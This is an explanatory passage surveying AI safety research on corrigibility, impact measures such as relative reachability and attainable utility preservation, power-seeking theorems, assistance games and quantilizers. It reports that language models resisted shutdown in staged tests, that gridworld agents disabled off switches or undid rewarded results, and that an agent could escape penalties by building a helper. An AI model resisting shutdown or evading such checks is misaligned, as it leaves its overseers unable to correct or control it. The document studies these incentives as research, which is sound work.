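The word "corrigibility" has also spread beyond theory, to the guidelines Anthropic publishes for its Claude language models. In them, Anthropic asks a model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, but leaves it free to object openly and to refuse tasks it finds wrong. Soares and colleagues originally asked a corrigible system to do four things: tolerate correction, not deceive the people in charge, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Anthropic's guidelines are close to the first two.

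Tests in which language models resisted shutdown during staged tasks have also renewed interest in the problem.

Language-model developers have only partly adopted corrigibility theory. They now pursue its practical aim by training models to accept correction and then checking how they behave. The theorists ask whether an agent has any incentive to resist correction, including in untested situations, and good behaviour in training does not answer that. A model that accepts correction because its training rewarded it might still have other goals that favour resistance, which is why Soares and colleagues wanted a design without the incentive.

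Few people work on the problem that corrigibility runs against an agent's natural incentives. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), which matches research agendas to long-standing problems in the field, lists six agendas under this problem. It lists 26 under the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors and 29 under goals that fail to carry over to new situations. An agenda can appear under more than one problem, and some consist of a single researcher's work, so the six may involve only a handful of people.

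## Impact measures, 2016 to 2026

Research on impact measures is about limiting the damage an AI with the wrong goal does before anyone corrects it, while corrigibility theory is about how people could correct it. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a robot gets more reward by smashing a vase than by walking round it. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they would then need separate penalties for scratched floors, spilled paint and every other kind of damage they wanted to prevent. An impact measure replaces this list with a single penalty on unnecessary change.

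Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the penalty a general form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state of the world and $s'$ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function $d$ scores how far the two differ, and the weight β sets how much the difference matters.

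The penalty has to stop the agent from breaking a vase but still let it break eggs when somebody asks for an omelette. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for each object it breaks. Walking through the vase would save time worth 2 points, so the agent goes round. An omelette earns 50 points and needs three eggs, so the agent breaks them. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however much people wanted it.

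### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works as long as only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. They called this behaviour interference.

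A second baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed a version of this in 2017, in which the comparison is with a world where nobody ever switched the AI on. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes the result it was rewarded for. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that is carrying it towards a fall. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

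A third baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it as "stepwise inaction", and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant when they revised their paper. With this baseline, the agent is penalised for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

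Stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the falling vase will break even if the agent then does nothing, so the agent isn't penalized when the vase lands. The fix is to simulate the future both after the action and after doing nothing, and immediately penalize the agent for any difference.

Even with this repair, the penalty does not prevent some delayed effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described an agent that has to leave a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the breakage. Closing the door does not remove that penalty, and leaving it open adds none, because once the agent is outside, the vase would also break if it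 did nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to turn back. An agent that compared the world with inaction since the start would close the door.

In both the door and conveyor belt examples, the agent can undo the result of something it has already done, which is desirable for the door but undesirable for the vase on the belt. The baseline of inaction since the start rewards undoing in both cases, while stepwise inaction rewards it in neither. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended inaction since the start, although they had found in earlier experiments that it led to offsetting. Their 2020 tests did not include the conveyor-belt vase.

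Both inaction baselines also need a definition of doing nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, pointed out that a self-driving car might let go of the wheel as the least disruptive course. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that on a winding road, a car left to itself is always about to crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. They suggested a more sensible default, such as following the road, but nobody knew how to define one for every task.

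### How to score the difference

The obvious way to score impact is by how hard it would be to return from the actual state to the baseline. If the baseline is unreachable, the penalty takes its maximum value, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed this effect with a box that blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box to the side leaves it movable, while pushing it down wedges it in a corner. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position in either case, so both routes receive the same penalty and it takes the shorter one, which wedges the box.

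Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline and asks how many it has lost:

$$d_{RR}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $R(s; x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. In a predictable world, $R(s; x)$ equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps on the shortest path and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 0.81 for a state two steps away and 0 for an unreachable one. At $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives the share of states that are no longer reachable.

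In a room with ten vases, each either whole or broken, a robot that breaks one can never again reach the states in which that vase is whole. Those are half of all states, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 1/2. Breaking a second vase raises it to 3/4, and a third to 7/8. Unlike the simple unreachability penalty, this one grows with the damage, but the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth. The formula also weights all states equally, regardless of what people care about. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, but this would bring back some of the human judgement that a general penalty was supposed to replace.

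Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, because it uses the distance between every pair of states. A world with a thousand states requires a million comparisons.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measured impact by changes in an agent's ability to achieve goals, rather than its ability to reach states. They imagined a factory robot whose designers have given it a faulty reward function. The designers can correct the function once they notice the mistake, but that is too late if the robot has already smashed the machinery. The robot should therefore keep its ability to pursue the correct goal, even though neither it nor the designers can yet write that goal down.

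They proposed giving the agent a set of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions, and penalising it whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. The best total reward an agent could get for a goal from where it stands is that goal's attainable utility. Spilled paint lowers it for every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine lowers it for everything the machine could make. Because so many goals depend on the same things, an agent that protects a random selection will often protect the right one too. They called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP:

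$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

In this formula, $R$ is the task reward, $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals, λ is the penalty weight and ∅ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility of goal $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and then pursues that goal as well as it can.

Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 but lowers the attainable value of a single auxiliary goal by 0.6, while a detour gives 0.9 and lowers nothing. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the agent takes the detour. The two routes are equal at λ = 1/6, and below that the agent takes the shortcut.

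The absolute value in the formula penalises the agent for becoming better able to achieve its auxiliary goals, as well as for becoming less able. Relative reachability penalises only losses. Turner and colleagues had the off switch in mind. If the operators are about to shut the agent down, doing nothing leaves it able to achieve almost no goals, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain, but the absolute value penalises it heavily.

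The original version divides the total penalty by the agent's total attainable utility under inaction, so that the result does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, small computer games in which an agent moves between squares. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three scores and trained agents with each combination on the restaurant, the vase on the belt and the box. Agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility did best with the stepwise baseline, avoiding the bad behaviour in all three games. With the starting-state baseline, agents trained with either score took the sushi. Agents trained with simple unreachability wedged the box with every baseline.

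β was set separately for each penalty and game by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored highest on a measure of true performance hidden from the agent. This is reasonable for showing which incentives a design creates, but a real-world designer would have no such score, since anyone who could write it down could use it as the reward.

Turner and colleagues built five games around a goal square or a simple task. Each game had one thing the agent had to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Most of the agents could simulate the consequences of their actions nine steps ahead. AUP used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. The comparison included versions of AUP with one design choice changed.

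| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction-since-start baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
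| AUP without simulation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

In the off-switch game, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best result is to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished. Only the two versions that could simulate delayed effects, penalised gains and did not use the starting state as a baseline accepted shutdown.

Relative reachability was tested with inaction since the start as its baseline and a penalty only for losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five games if it used their baseline and their treatment of gains. The table is therefore better evidence about those two choices than about whether to count states or goals.

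Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to make the agent careful in the crate game, although none of them had anything to do with crates. If attainable values for different goals were unrelated, finding one that happened to protect the crate should have taken an enormous number of random goals.

### SafeLife

Each gridworld of this kind has a few dozen states and one possible accident. Wainwright and Eckersley, at the Partnership on AI, built SafeLife to give researchers a harder test. It is based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns three points for each live cell it creates in a blue target area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns are worth no points, but they are fragile, and one careless step can set off a chain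 of changes.

The side-effect score measures how far the final green patterns differ from those that would have existed without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and each disturbed pattern adds roughly 4. The benchmark has 100 fixed levels of each type. Wainwright and Eckersley warned researchers not to train agents on the score. Training an agent to protect green cells would not test whether it could avoid side effects that nobody had specified.

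Their first agents, trained with the standard algorithm PPO to maximise the task reward, learned the basic tasks within two million steps. Side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as the agents stopped wandering about, but then levelled off even though the agents became more skilled.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. At a weight of 1, it gave a fair compromise on the static levels, though safety was still poor. At higher weights, the agents tended to do nothing. On levels with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, the penalty made matters worse because agents tended to destroy the spawners to keep the world closer to its starting state.

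In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP on SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. They could not learn 30 random goals over so many states, so they used one. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the resulting screens into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for a million steps to obtain this reward and for 3.9 million on the task with the penalty, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

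On the easiest task, creating patterns in a static world, the AUP agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of an ordinary PPO agent and earned more reward. On the task of removing red cells, it matched PPO's reward but still caused three quarters of the side effects. In a static world with more green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On the task with spawners, probably the hardest of the four, it earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of the side effects.

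The fixed penalty for changed cells matched or beat AUP on side effects in the static worlds, but it earned less reward. In worlds with spawners it usually earned none, because the agent wandered erratically. AUP's advantage was its small penalty for reversible changes, such as pushing a crate aside and later pushing it back.

These results were the best evidence that an impact measure could work beyond toy examples, but they have several weaknesses. Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, usually eight of them, and side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels. In separate runs on the easiest task, the same settings gave 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects, a smaller improvement than in the main comparison. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. This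 surprised Turner and colleagues, who could not explain it.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) takes another approach, training a separate "safety agent" on the side-effect signal that the game SafeLife can supply at each step. The agent is meant to carry over to new tasks. Environments outside games do not come with such a signal.

### Rewarding future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP both began as plausible formulas that worked in small experiments. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that smashes a vase cannot later put flowers in it.

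The agent therefore earns a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task, where each possible task is to reach some particular state:

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, which Krakovna and colleagues set equal for all tasks. $V_i(s)$ is $\gamma^N$ if task $i$ takes $N$ steps to complete from $s$. $D(s)$ adjusts for the chance that the current task ends now.

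This bonus brings back the problem of the sushi. Some future tasks would involve the dish, so the agent keeps it from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by having an imaginary second agent do nothing during the current task and then attempt the same future task. The real agent collects the bonus only once both have finished. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imaginary one needs $n'$, the value is

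$$V_i = \gamma^{\max(n,\, n')} = \min\big(\gamma^n,\, \gamma^{n'}\big)$$

If the customer eats the sushi when nobody interferes, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that needs it, so $\gamma^{n'}$ is 0 and saving the sushi earns no bonus. If the agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived, $\gamma^n$ is 0 and it loses the bonus for tasks that need the vase.

Taking the minimum also means that, in a predictable world, an agent with no task of its own has no reason to interfere. The bonus for any task can never exceed $\gamma^{n'}$, and an agent that does nothing gets exactly that amount for every task. Krakovna and colleagues left the extension to worlds with chance events for later work.

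They tested the method in four kinds of gridworld: the sushi restaurant, a vase in the agent's path, the box, and versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls. The numbers below are average side effects per episode, except for the sushi restaurant, where they are average interference.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-coin Sokoban | Three-coin Sokoban |
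|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For reversibility only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no imaginary agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network could handle the puzzle, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode. In a predictable world, the new bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction since the start, so the theory clarified an existing measure more than it produced a new one. The bonus also kept that measure's tendency to cause offsetting.

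### Helpers, weights and usefulness

An agent could escape these penalties by building a helper, because AUP measures only what the agent itself can attain. Suppose it builds a machine that will rearrange a factory but is programmed to leave the agent's own attainable values unchanged. The machine may become very powerful, but the agent is penalised only for the act of building it. With the stepwise baseline, the machine's later actions add no penalty because they would happen even if the agent now did nothing. Simulating the future at the time of building increases the penalty only if the machine's work changes what the agent can attain, which the agent can design it not to do. A baseline of inaction since the start keeps the machine's effects in the comparison, but the penalty still depends only on the agent's own options.

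Utility indifference failed in a similar way, because the agent had no reason to build a stop command into the machines it made. None of the experiments covers this kind of escape, since agents in the gridworlds can only move or stand still, and SafeLife 1.0 has no tasks with more than one agent.

The choice of penalty weight caused trouble in nearly every experiment. In the first AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the game, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any other goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore equal to the weight, λ, and the reward was 1. The agent gained 0.33 by finishing at λ = 0.67, but it never finished at any weight above 1 because the penalty exceeded the reward. On SafeLife, the AUP agent became more cautious when the final weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

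Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent did something useful. Krakovna and colleagues applied much the same rule in 2020, choosing the highest weight at which the agent could still earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it when they used the neural network. The rule does not require a list of side effects, but it assumes that as the weight falls, the agent starts doing useful work before it starts doing harm. Whether this is true depends on the task. If a task can only be completed destructively, following the rule means lowering the weight until the agent acts destructively.

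The penalty also sets no upper limit on damage. In the omelette example, where each broken object loses the agent 5 points, a task worth 50 points justifies breaking as many as nine objects, and a task worth 500 justifies breaking 99. An agent with a more valuable task may therefore do more harm, unless someone raises the penalty's weight along with the reward.

It is also doubtful whether a truly harmless agent would be worth having. People mostly want powerful AI to change things, for example by curing a disease or building a railway, and such changes affect thousands of unrelated goals. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that penalising gains as well as losses can stop an agent from making desirable changes. Turner and colleagues warned in 2020 that developers who want to stay ahead of competitors have a reason to leave out a penalty that lowers performance.

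These objections apply most strongly when an impact measure is the main safeguard on a very capable system. For a warehouse robot with a limited task, occasional lost performance might be acceptable, and the designers could check the robot's choices in advance. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) proposes another approach, in which people change an agent's surroundings when it doesn't know about its own side effects. Amazon had already done something similar to improve its warehouse robots' performance, for instance by covering skylights to reduce glare.

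### From side effects to power

AUP penalises large gains in an agent's options, and Turner next asked how often an agent would seek such gains. Many researchers had already argued that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, while critics replied that this projected human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of the question.

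They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state $s$, they took the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of the best total reward the agent could get from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the attainable utility of $R$, the quantity that AUP is meant to hold steady. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

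Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2 per step, so its power is 1/2. If it can either stay there or settle in a second state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Their main results concern how many reward functions favour each choice. For example, a fork might lead to one final state on the left and two on the right, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 assigned to the three states in some order. The left-hand state gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so going right is best in the other four. With nine final states on the right, going left would be best in only one order in ten. The theorems generalise this counting to show that whenever one part of the world contains a copy of the options in another part, plus others, at least half of the ways of assigning rewards favour the larger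 part.

Shutdown fits this pattern because it is a single state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues concluded that in many situations, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over the very long run. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that are nothing like the game's real score.

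The theorems support the premise of corrigibility theory that an agent needs no special motive to resist shutdown, and they explain why AUP penalises gains. They also imply that an agent with a randomly chosen goal would usually spare the vase, since breaking it removes options. The robot breaks the vase because its designers have given it a particular goal that gives the vase no value.

Turner and colleagues set out several limits to the results:

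- They apply to optimal policies, the best possible behaviour for a given reward. Even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings.
- They cover worlds with a finite number of states in which the agent sees everything. Most real tasks involve hidden information.
- "Most reward functions" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose.
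- An agent may keep its own options open without taking anyone else's away, and the theorems do not say when it would disempower people.

The third limit matters most for practical forecasts. The theorem is about a set of possible goals, so it gives the probability that a real system will seek power only if training picks a goal from that set more or less at random. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend beyond their assumptions, and they conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they had not proved either point.

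### After 2020

The main run of papers on impact measures lasted from June 2018 to October 2020. They came from a small circle that included Krakovna's group at DeepMind, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at Berkeley, and the two researchers who wrote SafeLife. They read one another's drafts and thanked one another in print. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund that gave Turner a grant. Compared with agent foundations, the work depended less on one institution, and it appeared at ordinary machine-learning conferences.

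Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines AUP and the power-seeking theorems. Its title reflects the shift in his attention from the accidents of a clumsy robot to the incentives of a capable one. By then fewer new impact measures were appearing, a decline that probably began in 2021. That date is based on the best-known papers, so a full count might shift it by a year or so.

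Nobody proved that a good impact measure was impossible. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues asked for follow-up work, mainly on a version that could run in larger worlds, a better baseline and a firmer theory. By the end of 2020, AUP was running in the larger world of SafeLife, and the future-tasks method had supplied a theory for predictable worlds. The baseline problem remained, because one of the two known designs failed in the door example and the other in the conveyor belt example. These failures could be signs of a dead end, but they are two counterexamples in toy worlds, and a few more years of work might have solved the problem.

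AUP returned in 2026 in a paper on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI when people can check only some of its work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the comparison between an action and a safe default but allows any kind of score in place of attainable utilities. Earlier researchers had set the penalty's weight, λ, by trial and error. The new method adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that set error rates without strong assumptions about the data. This guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The guarantee requires a way to recognise undesirable outcomes when they happen, whereas the researchers of 2018 had hoped for a penalty that would work on side effects nobody had thought of.

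## Assistance games, quantilizers and other small theory programmes, 2015 to 2026

Several research groups worked on corrigibility and impact measures, but other lines of theory from the same decade each depended on a single university centre, a single non-profit, or one or two people. Each also had its own mathematical problems.

### Assistance games

An impact measure limits the damage a machine does in pursuing whatever goal its designers wrote down. In an assistance game, a machine and a person share a reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is. The off-switch game is a very small example. Fern and colleagues described assistance games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

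Write θ for the person's goal. At each step the person takes an action $a^H$, the machine takes an action $a^R$, and both want to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and the discount γ gives later rewards less weight. The machine never sees θ and has to work it out from what the person does.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, explained why assistance games might be better than training on human approval. Training on approval can reward a system for misleading people into approving bad answers. In an assistance game the reward depends on θ, so the system gains nothing by misleading the person. As in the off-switch game, the system also has a reason to ask when it is unsure.

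Two difficulties had kept these games small. The machine must track how likely each possible goal is, revise its estimates after each action the person takes, and plan with future revisions in mind. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this kind of planning is intractable in general. The machine also needs a realistic model of how people behave, or it will misread them. Most earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

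Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger test in a version of Minecraft. A builder and an assistant work on a house together, but only the builder can see the plan. Both can place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each mistake. Digging out the foundation takes little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations takes a lot.

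Assistants trained with the algorithm PPO built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because an assistant's guesses are usually wrong early in training, so it learns mainly not to place blocks. An assistant that is 70% sure a block belongs in a certain place gains an expected 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points by placing it, while one that is 30% sure loses an expected 0.4. The best of their adjusted versions built 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warned that this could teach it to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

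AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because the rules of the game determine the result of each move. An assistant knows neither how the person will respond nor the value of placing a block, so a neural network learns to predict both. The network represents the goal as the probability of each of ten block types at each of 1,100 positions, which takes 11,000 numbers, far fewer than a separate probability for every possible house. A simulated builder needed 200 actions when working alone and 158 with the trained assistant, which built 27% of the house.

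The simulated builder had to behave like a person. Builders trained only to maximise reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. Builders trained to imitate recorded players predicted people's moves well but worked too slowly. They finished at most 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. Builders that combined imitation with search came close on both prediction and speed. The recordings covered 18 sessions with five people.

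Laidlaw and colleagues used this combined builder to compare three kinds of assistant. One predicted the builder's next moves and acted when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. Another started from the same model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
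| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each person built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a skilled human. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

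The experiment shows that large assistance games can be solved well enough to be useful, which many researchers had doubted. It is weaker evidence that the method beats current ways of training assistants. The imitating assistant learned from only half of the 18 sessions, and the experiment did not include a comparison with full training on human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues thought such training would be hard to apply to single moves such as a step to the left. The experiment also did not test whether the assistant would avoid deception or accept being switched off.

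*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the person has a wish that the machine cannot see and makes a move that it can see, and the machine then responds. The two need a shared code linking wishes, moves and responses. With 10 possible wishes, 5 moves and 5 responses, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$ pairs of strategies, about 30 billion. The algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's total reward, minus a shortfall whose average per round becomes negligible. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

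The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a learning algorithm, which real people won't do. It also assumes that the sequence of wishes does not depend on the machine's past actions.

Assistance games stalled for most of the decade, and Laidlaw and colleagues called them "poorly studied" as a way of training assistants. Companies took up the practical side by training on human feedback, while the theory stayed mainly at Berkeley. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan co-wrote both the off-switch paper and *AssistanceZero*, and Arb Research lists Dragan among Google DeepMind's safety staff. The main obstacle was the amount of computation required, which better algorithms have reduced. Laidlaw and colleagues now propose treating a chat with a language model as an assistance game, with a second model judging the result against a task description hidden from the assistant.

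### Quantilizers

In an assistance game, the machine still tries to maximise something. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a machine designed to stop short of the maximum.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution *P*, a list of ordinary actions and how often each occurs. *P* might describe what a careful employee would do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, measured by how often they occur, and picks one of those at random in proportion to *P*. At *q* = 1 it imitates the employee, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions on the list.

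The actions outside the best fraction get probability zero. The actions inside it had a total probability of *q* and must now add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q*. If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets only part of its share. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula that also covers ties. In every case

$$Q(a) \le \frac{P(a)}{q}.$$

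Now let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Nobody needs to know what it is. The expected harm from the quantilizer is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a),$$

which is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level.

Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a disaster costing $1 million, so the expected harm is $100 per action. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1,000. It reaches that level only if the utility function ranks every disastrous action in the best tenth, as might happen if the function wrongly rewards disasters. A maximiser with the same faulty function would choose a disaster every time, causing $1 million of harm per action. The quantilizer gives up fairly little utility for this protection. If the utilities of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best tenth averages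 95.

The quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any rule that guarantees the same bound on expected harm with the same information. If a rule gave some action more than $P(a)/q$, and that action were the only harmful one, the expected harm would exceed the bound. The quantilizer stays within this limit for every action and puts as much probability as it can on the best ones.

A quantilizer's safety bound is only as good as its base distribution. In the paper version of *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compared quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even though nobody has checked the apple. But they also asked where a trusted distribution would come from.

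The bound also weakens quickly as people ask for better plans. To find a plan so good that a careful employee would think of it only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs *q* of about one in a million, which could raise an ordinary risk of one in a billion to one in a thousand. Quantilizing each step of a ten-step plan separately with *q* = 0.1 also weakens the bound, because some sequences of steps can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as usual. Choosing the whole plan at once avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

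There was little follow-up work on quantilizers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied them to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but left open how an agent could set its own threshold for a good enough reward. Carey, who had criticised the off-switch game, gave his own definition of a quantilizer in 2019. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) cites Taylor and studies agents that aim to meet several targets on average instead of maximising a score.

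Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), discusses Taylor's work among methods that make agents optimise less strongly. The intuition is that an agent has to search harder to find a way to cheat than to find the behaviour its designers want. DeepMind's researchers did not expect such methods to be worthwhile, because they limit an agent's planning everywhere, including where it is harmless. They were more positive about training agents to plan only a short way ahead.

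Taylor's bound still holds, so quantilizers are not a dead end. The objections are about how much performance they lose and where the base distribution comes from. Language models partly resolve the second, since a model trained on human text is itself a distribution over things people might write. One common technique draws *n* answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. An answer can win only if it is among the *n* draws, so its probability is at most *n* times its ordinary probability, which is Taylor's limit with *n* in place of 1/*q*. To that extent language-model work has absorbed the idea, but as a theory quantilization stalled soon after the first paper and never had its own research group.

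### Infra-Bayesianism

A quantilizer needs a reliable probability distribution. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda studies agents that have no such distribution for their environment. Its best-known part is infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions and the agent plans for the worst one in the set.

The usual guarantees of learning theory don't cover an agent too small to describe its world exactly, and they can fail even in simple games. Suppose Alice and Bob are learning to play against each other, and each assumes that the other's strategy is on a certain list. The strategy that learns to do well against everything on the list may not be on it, and if Alice uses that strategy, Bob's assumption is false.

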